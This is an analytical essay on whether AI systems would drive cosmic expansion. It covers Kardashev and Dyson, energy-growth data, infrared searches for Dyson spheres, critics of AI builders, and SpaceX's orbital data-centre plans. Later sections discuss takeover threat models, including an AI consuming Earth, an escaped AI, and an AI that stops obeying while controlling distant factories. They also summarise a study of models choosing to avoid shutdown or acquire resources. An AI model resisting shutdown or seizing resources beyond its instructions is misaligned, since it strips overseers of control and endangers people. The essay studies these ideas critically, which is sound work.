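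Han and colleagues regard this as a physical form of natural selection and propose that the same law would drive civilizations up the Kardashev scale. They acknowledge that physicists have not generally accepted such principles. Even if the law is correct, it implies only that a system produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow. In the experiment, a resistor connected to the power supply limited the current. An AI's constraints might include laws, owners and an off switch, and we can't learn how strong those will be from experiments on silver particles.

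The circuit also makes a poor model of a civilization that uses more and more energy. Let V be the supply voltage, s the resistance of the resistor, and c the resistance of the chain. The heat given off each second is

chain: V²c / (c + s)²

whole circuit: V² / (c + s)

The chain gives off the most heat when its resistance, c, equals s. If c falls further, the whole circuit gives off more heat but the chain gives off less. When the circuit's heat reaches 90 percent of its maximum, the chain's heat has fallen to 36 percent of its peak. So if the chain represents a civilization, its energy use eventually declines. Han and colleagues instead compare the heat from the supply circuit to the energy that a civilization uses outside living bodies. The experiment doesn't show which comparison is right.

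### The critics of AI builders

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticize AI developers on grounds that don't depend on any view about Dyson spheres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future should be a top priority). In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and they urge researchers to work on systems for defined tasks instead.

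Torres makes the connection to cosmic expansion more directly in popular essays. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, describes a vision of colonizing the universe and running vast simulations on planet-sized computers. Torres argues that this vision underlies the views of both people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who want to build it faster. In a later essay, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres writes that all these camps want posthumans to "colonize the universe and climb the Kardashev scale".

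The essay illustrates this with an imaginary party in Silicon Valley, which is weak evidence for a claim about everyone in a movement. Torres's historical claim that these movements grew partly out of the Extropians is better supported, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both subscribed to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Torres defends it as "a term of intellectual history", which is a modest claim and doesn't imply that the beliefs it covers are false.

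In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, criticizes plans for space, claims about AI and the supposed need for endless growth, according to a review in Undark (2025). The book discusses ideas such as taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, according to another review, *We're Not Going to Colonize Mars*. In a passage that Torres quotes, Becker describes an ideology in which "all limits to economic growth and energy usage will melt away".

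These critics are largely concerned with what people want AI to do. One can reject the wish to fill the universe with happy digital minds and still accept the prediction that a paperclip-making AI would take the Earth apart. Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, makes a similar distinction. He attacks the claim that humanity has a moral duty to colonize the solar system, but not the general idea of going there.

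Torres's criticism affects how people rank the dangers of AI. Torres says longtermists think the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be the loss of trillions of possible future people, rather than the deaths of the eight billion now alive. Someone who rejects that judgement has less reason to put AI ahead of every other problem, but an AI that took the resources people need to live would still kill them.

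Technical objections to astroengineering do bear on the prediction itself, regardless of who first had the idea or why. If a Dyson swarm or a self-copying probe is impossible to build, an AI couldn't build one either.

### What an idea's origin can show

The origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Stapledon's novel helped give Dyson the idea of surrounding a star, but that is no reason to doubt his calculation of the heat such a structure would give off. Origins matter more when a belief has little other support. In 1964 Kardashev expected growth to continue mainly because he saw no reason for it to slow. If he expected this because he was living through a boom, his expectation is poor evidence about civilizations elsewhere. Dyson's claim that any intelligent species would expand to its Malthusian limits is open to the same objection.

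Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't rest on such intuitions about growth. Whether a chess robot would play better with more computers doesn't depend on how fast people's energy use grew in the 1960s. The historical and anthropological criticisms therefore don't weaken this argument. Gallow and Thorstad challenge it more appropriately, by examining how goals relate to choices. The historical and anthropological criticisms do weaken a different argument, that AI will expand because advanced beings always do, and they are a reason to distrust the sense of inevitability that pictures of Dyson spheres create.

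The examples used to illustrate Omohundro and Bostrom's argument could still reflect the values of industrial society. The best-known ones, making paperclips and calculating pi, involve goals that can never be satisfied. People who live in growing economies may find such goals typical and treat an AI that stops once it has enough as an exception that needs explaining, but the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't support this view.

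The critics' point about industrial values could also be a warning about AI, because AI systems learn from human writing and companies that want to grow decide what to train them for. Aliens would have developed independently, so they would have no particular reason to share those values. If a company rewarded an AI system for raising profits without limit, the system might learn to value growth even if most intelligent beings elsewhere did not. Expansion would then result from how people had trained that system, and they could train the next one differently.

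## Do energy records and sky surveys support unlimited growth?

Two sets of data help test whether the expansionist assumption is right. The first is the record of human energy use since Kardashev's 1964 forecast. The second comes from infrared telescopes, which should be able to detect the waste heat of any civilization that has done what he and Dyson expected.

### Sixty years of energy use

Kardashev assumed that energy use would rise 1 percent a year, and it has risen about twice as fast. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, the astronomer S. Gurovich puts world energy use at 4.95 terawatts (trillion watts) in 1965 and 20.16 terawatts in 2024. He fitted an exponential curve to the sixty yearly figures and got a growth rate of 2.01 percent a year. The first and last figures alone imply 2.4 percent. The fitted rate is lower because the curve follows the large recent totals most closely, and growth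 has slowed. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives an average of 2.14 percent since 1964.

The growth rate of world energy use has never been constant for long. Estimates for 1800 put energy use at about 0.7 terawatts, which implies average growth of about 1.2 percent a year from 1800 to 1965. Since 1965, a straight line fits the record as well as an exponential curve does. The line rises by 0.244 terawatts a year, which is 4.9 percent of the 1965 total but 1.2 percent of the 2024 total.

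The line and the curve each account for 98.7 percent of the variation in the data. A standard statistical comparison slightly favours the line, but the uncertainty is more than three times the size of the difference. By 2064 the line would reach about 30 terawatts and the curve about 45, so a few more decades of data might show which fits better. If both are extended further, the curve would reach the Sun's output around the year 3547, while the line would take 1.6×10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

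Gurovich concludes that growth has been "sub-exponential" and that Dyson spheres are therefore unlikely ever to be common. His comparison doesn't support this, because it can't distinguish between the two models. He calls the linear model's waiting time physically absurd, but then relies on it to explain why astronomers have found no Dyson spheres. The number isn't absurd. It follows from assuming that growth adds the same amount each year.

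Some of his other arguments are no stronger. He objects that an exponential curve rises every year, whereas energy use fell in 2009 and 2020, but his straight line also rises every year. One passage says the exponential curve would take about 3,500 years to reach the Sun's output. The correct figure is about 1,600 years, and he apparently gave the calendar year instead. He does acknowledge that his data cover one civilization over six decades, and that neighbouring years are not independent, so his margin of error is too narrow.

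Gurovich is right that a growth rate of 1 percent was too low, but this hardly weakens Kardashev's argument. Kardashev had cited a projection of 3 to 4 percent and chose 1 percent to be cautious, and faster growth would only produce a Type II civilization sooner. Energy use has clearly grown, but the record can't show that it will keep growing at a constant percentage, as Kardashev's forecast requires.

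### How growth heats a planet

Gurovich also rules out the exponential curve because of waste heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) calculated how long energy use could keep growing on an Earth-like planet before the waste heat made it uninhabitable. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had raised the same problem in the 1960s. Waste heat is separate from the greenhouse effect, so a society that burned no fossil fuels would still face the problem.

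A planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much energy as it takes in. Waste heat adds to the intake, so the surface has to warm until it radiates the extra energy too. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, which gives

ΔT / T0 = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S)]^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming, T0 is the original temperature (288 kelvin for the Earth), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. The Earth's waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree.

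Balbi and Lingam use two danger levels. Ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of 6 degrees could be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42 degrees of warming, a planet enters a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it can lose much of its water to space. Their formula gives the following times:

| Warming | Waste heat, compared with today | Years from 1800 at 1% growth | Years from now at 1% | Years from now at 2% |
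|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 500 times | 970 | 630 | 310 |
| 42 degrees | 4,300 times | 1,180 | 840 | 420 |

Balbi and Lingam's estimate of about 1,000 years counts from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for the Earth. The estimate depends little on the details of the climate. If each unit of energy produced only a tenth as much heat, growth of 1 percent a year would bring total heat back to the same level in about 230 years.

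Solar power heats the planet less than nuclear or fossil power does, because sunlight that strikes a panel would mostly have warmed the planet anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected. At best, solar power causes 30 percent as much heating, which delays the same warming by about 120 years at 1 percent growth. But the supply of sunlight is also limited. Covering the whole Earth with perfectly black panels would capture all the sunlight that reaches it and warm it by about 27 degrees.

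Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes. A species could keep growing until its planet is uninhabitable, stop or nearly stop growing, or move its energy use into space. They also mention shading the planet, which would delay the problem. Physics rules out only growing forever on one planet. Whether people see the limit as a reason to leave or to stop growing depends on whether they assume continued growth or staying on the planet. Kardashev knew about the limit in 1971 and favored moving into space. Gurovich argues that the same limit rules out exponential growth to Type II, but this is true only if the civilization stays on its planet.

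People wouldn't have to leave Earth to live well. If 30 billion people each used four times today's world average energy use per person, they would need about 285 terawatts, or less than 0.2 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if none of that power were solar, its waste heat would warm the planet by less than 0.2 degrees. A large, rich population could therefore stay far below the heat limit, as long as its energy use eventually levelled off.

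Both danger levels concern living things and liquid water. An AI that needed neither would have less reason to stay below them, although it would still have to cool its computers. Whether it kept building past those levels would depend on whether it cared about living things.

### Adding AI to the curve

Nachtrieb and Smith ask what happens if AI speeds up the growth in energy use. Much of their paper shows how quickly exponential growth exhausts resources that seem endless. They estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to meet the world's energy needs at today's rate of use for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year, the deuterium would run out in about 1,930 years.

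Space doesn't remove the problem. Kardashev had already concluded that the speed of light would end exponential growth, and Nachtrieb and Smith work out how far a civilization could get first. Suppose that it fills a sphere of radius X and collects the light of every star inside it. Its power is then proportional to X³, so its power grows at three times the rate at which its radius grows. Exponential growth at a yearly rate r therefore has to end when

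X = 3c / r

where c is the speed of light. At 1 percent a year this happens at a radius of 300 light-years, and at 15 percent it happens at 20 light-years. The same limit would apply to an AI.

Nachtrieb and Smith chose an annual growth rate of 15 percent because electricity use by data centres grew at about that rate over the last five years. If all energy use grew that fast, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years, compared with about 1,000 years at 1 percent.

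But AI accounts for only a small part of energy use. Data centres used about 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024. If their use grew by 15 percent a year, it would take 40 years to match what the whole world uses today, and only then would the 67 years begin. By the end of those 67 years, their energy use would have grown about nine-million-fold, a projection based on a decade of data. Under Kaplan's rule that a forecast should reach no further than its data, the projection could run only to the mid-2030s, when data centres growing at 15 percent a year would use about 1 percent of the energy the world uses today.

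Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on. They also call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if the growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has an interest in that conclusion, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Data centres are using more electricity because companies are building them and customers are paying for the results, so the trend doesn't show that any AI system wants more energy.

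### Looking for the heat

If other civilizations have kept growing, some of them should be visible. In 1983 the Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS) surveyed 96 percent of the sky and found about 250,000 infrared sources. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched 10,982 IRAS spectra for the smooth spectrum expected of a Dyson sphere at a temperature between 100 and 600 kelvin. Old stars wrapped in dust can look very similar, so he discarded sources whose spectra showed silicon carbide or silicates, and sources that other astronomers had already identified.

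Sixteen candidates were left, all ambiguous. The best looked like a complete Dyson sphere at 376 kelvin, but a standard catalogue lists it as a carbon star, a kind of old star that is often dusty. It is about 140 light-years away if it is as bright as the Sun, but it could also be a red giant thousands of light-years away.

Carrigan estimated that the instrument could have detected a complete sphere around a star like the Sun out to 300 parsecs, or nearly 1,000 light-years. About a million Sun-like stars lie within that distance. A partial sphere, such as a ring covering half a percent of the sky around its star, could be detected only within a tenth of that distance, which cuts the volume searched to a thousandth. Carrigan also dropped 43 sources because their data were too noisy to judge, so some of them could still be Dyson spheres.

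Another search looked for whole galaxies full of them, using the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a later space telescope. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015) argues that if settlers fill a galaxy as quickly as Hart calculated, most galaxies should be either empty or full. A full galaxy would give off much of its energy as waste heat.

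An earlier paper in the same series (2014) reports that very few, if any, of the galaxies WISE detected contain a civilization whose waste heat exceeds 40 percent of the galaxy's starlight. This is strong evidence against Kardashev's Type III civilizations, at least as he originally defined them. It does not rule out civilizations that use a tenth of their galaxy's light, or that spread everywhere while using very little energy, as Hanson's fastest colonists would.

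### The Hephaistos candidates

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent search for Dyson spheres around individual stars. It combined WISE data with two other surveys to check about five million stars within 300 parsecs, and found seven candidates, all small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. Each gave off too much infrared light for an ordinary star, as it would if a partial sphere were capturing roughly 7 to 17 percent of its output. Later work added three more candidates.

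At these wavelengths, WISE blurs a point of light over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it can't separate a star from a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of background objects near B and C, suggestive evidence near A, and marginal evidence near H and J. It found no clear signs of contamination in D, E, F or I.

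Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since settled the cases of D and E. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere would be too close to its star for Webb to separate the two, so its heat would appear to come from the star itself. The observed heat came from the galaxies instead. At a wavelength of 15 microns, the star supplied only about 2 percent of the light from D and 10 percent from E.

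F and I are the only remaining candidates with no sign of a background galaxy, but archival data had shown no sign of one for D either. Until someone observes them with a sharper telescope, a galaxy is the more likely explanation for both F and I.

Zackrisson and colleagues also worked out why Suazo and colleagues had underestimated the problem. The earlier team had calculated a chance of about 12 in a million that a misleading galaxy lies close to any given star. They applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars may have been in that group only because a background galaxy made them look bright. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. This is probably too high, because other checks would have caught many of these galaxies, but it shows that a search for rare objects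 among millions of stars can easily pick up chance alignments.

### Swarms that need tending

Even if a civilization built a Dyson sphere, it might not last long enough for astronomers to find. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what happens to a swarm of orbiting objects after its builders stop steering it. Once orbits cross, objects collide at tens of kilometres a second. Each collision throws out fragments that can destroy more of the swarm, so collisions become more frequent.

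For a swarm in completely random orbits, the average time before an object's first collision is about

t = P / (2πF)

where P is the time an object takes to orbit the star and F is the share of the star's light that the swarm blocks. A full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun has a P of one year and an F of 1, so t is about two months. If the swarm blocked only 1 percent of the light, t would be 16 years. The fragments then speed up the destruction, and Lacki estimates that a full swarm would be rubble within days.

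Instead of using random orbits, sensible builders could arrange the objects in belts that never cross, but the gravity of planets and companion stars would slowly disturb the belts. Lacki finds that in many systems orbits would begin to cross within millions of years, and sometimes much sooner. *Dust to Dust* (2026) makes the same argument about swarms that have long gone without maintenance.

Megastructures may still be possible, and a civilization or an AI that kept steering and repairing its swarm could keep it going. But Lacki's argument changes what a survey can find. Suppose each of the million Sun-like stars within IRAS's reach has a Dyson sphere at some point in a ten-billion-year life. If each sphere lasts a million years, about 100 should exist at any time, many more than Carrigan's 16 candidates. If each lasts 10,000 years, there should be only one, and the survey might easily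 have missed it.

### What a null result can show

A survey that finds no Dyson spheres has the same weakness as the empty sky, since civilizations may be rare or may rarely expand, and Lacki's argument adds that their structures may not last. How much the survey can tell us depends on how many civilizations it could have detected. Let λ be the average number of civilizations within a survey's reach that it would detect if they had expanded, and p the share that do expand. The chance of finding nothing is then

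e^(−λp)

| λ | Chance of finding nothing if half expand | Chance of finding nothing if 1 in 1,000 expands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 61% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 99% |

If λ is 10, an empty survey is about 150 times as likely when expansion is rare as when it is common, so it would be good evidence that expansion is rare. If λ is 0.01, an empty survey is almost equally likely either way, so we would learn practically nothing about p from it. No one knows which row is correct. Gurovich's explanation, that energy use grows too slowly for anyone to reach Type II, fits the empty surveys, but so does the view that civilizations almost never arise.

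Better telescopes can increase λ by reaching more stars and detecting smaller partial spheres, but λ will stay close to zero if there is no one within reach. The most useful discovery would be civilizations detected in some other way, such as through radio signals or industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere. If astronomers found a hundred long-lived civilizations this way and none gave off unusual heat, they would have real evidence that expansion is uncommon.

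Even finding no expanding civilizations would be little evidence of what an AI wants. Civilizations might fail to expand because their AIs had modest goals, or because the AIs wanted to expand and their makers always stopped them. They might also never have built such an AI, or have collapsed first. These explanations have very different implications for people building AI now, but they would all look the same through an infrared telescope.

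Finding a Dyson sphere wouldn't settle what a particular AI on Earth would do either. It would prove that somebody had built one, which would remove most doubts about the engineering, but it would be one exception among five million stars.

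## Who uses the expansionist picture of AI today, and for what?

Kardashev and Dyson used the idea of an expanding civilization to decide what astronomers should look for. People who write about AI now use it as a warning about what an AI would do to the Earth, as a forecast of the technology AI will invent, and as a plan that companies should carry out.

### The warning

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". They can leave the end unspecified because, like Bostrom, they expect resources to help with almost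 any goal.

A review in The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, describes several ways this could happen. The AI might turn all the planet's organic matter into computing resources, or boil the oceans dry by using them as coolant. If people survived that long, the AI would build a Dyson swarm and leave the Earth in darkness. The book also contains a short science fiction story, which Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* summarises. In the story, an escaped AI releases self-copying nanobots that convert the Earth's living matter into computing hardware, and "the thing that ate Earth" later does the same to countless other planets.

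Most of these deaths require no astroengineering. Nanobots could consume living matter without leaving the planet. Boiling away the oceans would take about 3.7×10^27 joules, or nearly 700 years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so doing it faster would require fusion or power from space. But people would die long before the oceans were gone. Mindplex also reports the argument that waste heat alone could make the Earth uninhabitable, which by Balbi and Lingam's figures would take a few thousand times today's energy use.

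Only the Dyson swarm depends on the AI going into space. Even then, the AI could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight and lose very little, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that it wouldn't care about people enough to do so.

According to a review in Lawfare, the book's central thesis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human values, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. None of these is about space, so all three would remain open even if Dyson swarms were proved impossible.

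Soares also gives a reason an AI might kill people that doesn't depend on a need for resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Even an AI that wanted few resources would therefore have a reason to stop people from building rivals. Killing everyone is only one way to do that, and an AI that cared nothing for people would choose whichever way was easiest and most reliable.

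### The forecast

Some forecasters expect AI to produce the technology of cosmic expansion very soon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies AI trends, describes a common claim that nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft will arrive within a few years of automated AI research. It quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AIs starts working. Her examples are the spacecraft and molecular nanotechnology, not Dyson swarms.

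Epoch AI divides the claim into two parts. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all of AI research, which the essay considers quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build such things in a couple of years. This assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of very good workers, and the essay objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard the technologies are to build. It proposes a procedure for doing so:

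1. Choose one technology and define it concretely. An example is a probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

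Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart comes close to this, but they don't specify how many AIs would work on the problem or how fast the AIs would think. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the full procedure. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks.

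Going from humanity's present power use of 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, so the total time depends heavily on how long each one takes. At four weeks each, they would take less than three and a half years. At one a year, they would take 44 years, and at the current growth rate of around 2 percent a year, about 1,500 years. Only the first 13 doublings could use sunlight that reaches the Earth. The other 31 would need mines, factories and launchers in space, where Binder's result for a solar industry with robot labour may not apply. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a single batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, which is already longer than the boldest forecasts allow.

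Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would manage by starting with a billion AIs that merely match top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the smarter ones still might. Epoch AI also defends this kind of engineering by citing past successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, made 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It acknowledges in the essay that it picked its examples from the successes.

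The procedure estimates what AIs could build, without considering what they or their owners would want to build. Dyson did the same in 1966, and it is a sensible way to study how hard something would be to build. Forecasting that Dyson swarms will exist also requires a reason to think that AIs or their owners would want to build them.

*On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, predicts that machines will largely replace the Sun within the next 10,000 years. It argues that if several agents compete, those with more machines and better technology will have an advantage. This is a selection argument like Hanson's, and it applies only if there are real rivals. If the agents coordinate instead, the essay predicts that they will be somewhat wary of decisions that are hard to reverse, but will use up the Sun anyway because they could later convert the machines into other machines. That seems a weak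 reason, because the agents would still lose the option of an intact Sun.

### The programme

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, about a hundred times as many as in its Starlink internet network. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", and cites Kardashev's 1964 paper in a footnote to explain the term. SpaceX also asked for waivers of the rules requiring it to deploy the satellites on schedule and post a bond.

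Kardashev's influence on SpaceX is documented, and it is of a new kind. SpaceX uses his category as a goal, whereas Bostrom used Dyson's engineering to estimate how much an AI could obtain.

Three days later SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. Musk described the merged company's mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun", according to Fortune (2026). In his memo, he envisaged adding 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year and eventually launching a terawatt a year from Earth, according to Telecompetitor. Factories and electromagnetic launchers on the Moon could raise this to between 500 and 1,000 terawatts a year, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*.

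SpaceX uses the same language in its offer of shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" as humanity's next step, leading to Type II. The commercial argument is that AI needs exponentially growing resources and that power grids can't keep up. US electricity generation grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. The company says solar panels in space can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground. It expects to start deploying the satellites as early as 2028.

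SpaceX's glossary defines a Type II civilization as one that harnesses a star's full output "to power unprecedented growth and sustain the civilization’s existence". Kardashev's 1964 definition specified only the amount of energy, so SpaceX added the motive.

*The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (Phillips, 2026) notes that SpaceX also mentions a "petawatt-scale AI constellation" in the filing and concedes that some of the technologies involved "do not exist". Musk has gone further in public, predicting that a tiny share of the Sun's energy could power AI far smarter than humanity (*'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'*, Business Today, 2026). The table adds each of these amounts to humanity's current energy use and compares the total with Type II on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale.

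| Goal | Power | Compared with world energy use today | Place on the scale (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of launches from Earth | 1 terawatt | 0.05 times | 0.73 |
| Petawatt constellation | 1,000 terawatts | 50 times | 0.90 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 380 million terawatts | 19 million times | 1.46 |
| Type II, the Sun's whole output | 3.8×10^14 terawatts | 19 trillion times | 2.06 |

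The petawatt constellation would still leave humanity short of Sagan's Type I. If humanity added 1,000 terawatts every year, it would need 380 billion years to match the Sun's output, more than 27 times the age of the universe. As in Kardashev's original calculation, the plan reaches a star's output only if growth stays exponential.

Musk also stands to gain personally from some of this growth. Kerber, a Reuters journalist, reports that one of Musk's share awards depends partly on SpaceX operating data centres in space with at least 100 terawatts of computing capacity, or about five times humanity's current energy use. The company must also reach a series of market values, which The Edge Singapore puts at $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. A separate award requires a colony of at least a million people on Mars, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million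 People* (2026).

Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* objects that using the scale as a slogan promotes expansion "seemingly for its own sake". It argues that fusion could probably meet any energy need we can now imagine, without our having to enclose the Sun, and warns that crowding Earth's orbit with satellites could set off a cascade of collisions. SpaceX does cite demand for AI and protection against extinction as reasons to expand, but neither comes close to requiring Type II. A settlement on Mars would protect against many disasters on Earth while using a tiny fraction of a star's output.

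### From a fear to a hope

In August 2014, Musk posted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Arena Magazine, *The Silicon Man*). A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk has since recast the warning and now says humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still has concerns about safety.

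Others in the industry held this view earlier. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, uses similar ideas to argue that people should speed up AI and climb the Kardashev scale. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, at first wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders reason that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more and more energy, and that intelligent systems are especially good at this. They say they have no special loyalty to biological life.

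The physical premise resembles the disputed law that Han and colleagues tested on silver particles. Even if the premise is true, a physical tendency doesn't oblige us to promote it, just as iron's tendency to rust doesn't oblige us to help it rust.

### Expanding because somebody asked

If SpaceX or another company pursues such a plan, it may well use AI systems to design the satellites and run the factories. Those systems would gather energy and matter because their owners told them to. Omohundro and Bostrom had to argue that an AI with some other goal would seek resources as a means, but here acquiring resources would be the task itself. Gallow's doubts about random desires don't apply either, because the owners would have chosen a goal that requires expansion.

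This route to expansion is more ordinary and in some ways easier to control. SpaceX has to apply for licences and persuade investors, and its managers can change their minds. If they decide to stop, the AI will stop too, as long as it follows instructions.

Much also depends on how the owner words the goal. The computing condition in Musk's share award has a threshold of 100 terawatts, and an AI with only that target could stop once it got there, while the goal of "perpetually expanding" has no stopping point. There is no sign that SpaceX has given its AI model, Grok, either goal. SpaceX describes Grok as "truth-seeking" and built on Musk's mission to understand the universe. But that mission has no obvious end either, and Kardashev argued in 1971 that an unlimited appetite for information would lead to a growing need for mass and energy.

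If AI systems fill the sky with solar panels because people asked them to, that won't show they have a convergent drive to do so. Finding such a drive would require looking for systems that took more than their instructions called for.

Owners might not stay in charge, however. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control. Musk concluded that SpaceX must build it before other companies do. Landymore reasonably asks why it would matter who built it first.

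If Musk is right about control, human instructions would explain only how the expansion began. An AI that stopped obeying would already have factories, launchers and a power supply, some of them far from anyone who could switch them off. This would bring it closer to the near-absolute power that Tarsney thinks would tempt most agents. So carrying out the programme could make Yudkowsky and Soares's warning more plausible, even for an AI that would have found it too risky to seize the same resources from a single data centre.

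### Learning from what people write about AI

People might also make an AI expansionist by accident. Language models learn from text, some of which describes how AI will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they call the first controlled study of whether these descriptions affect a model's behaviour.

The researchers trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and varied the material about AI in their training text. For two of the models, extra documents written by other AI systems made up about 1 percent of that text. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good action and a bad one. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would always help with many possible goals.

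| What the model read about AI | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the extra documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Part of the effect survived further training in following instructions and behaving safely. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

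The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Random guessing would give a bad choice half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance, and the extra accounts of bad behaviour made no difference in the other scenarios. After the further training, the model first trained on those accounts chose badly less often than the model first trained on ordinary text. This gives little support to the worry that books like Yudkowsky and Soares's will bring about what they warn against. The filtered model's better results do suggest that ordinary writing about AI has some bad influence, but the filter removed favourable accounts as well as frightening ones. All these models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between written options, which is very different from running a factory.

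Tice and colleagues varied whether the AIs in the documents behaved well, not whether they expanded, so the experiment doesn't test expansionist text in particular. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels because its owners asked it to, as in SpaceX's plans, could count as well behaved.

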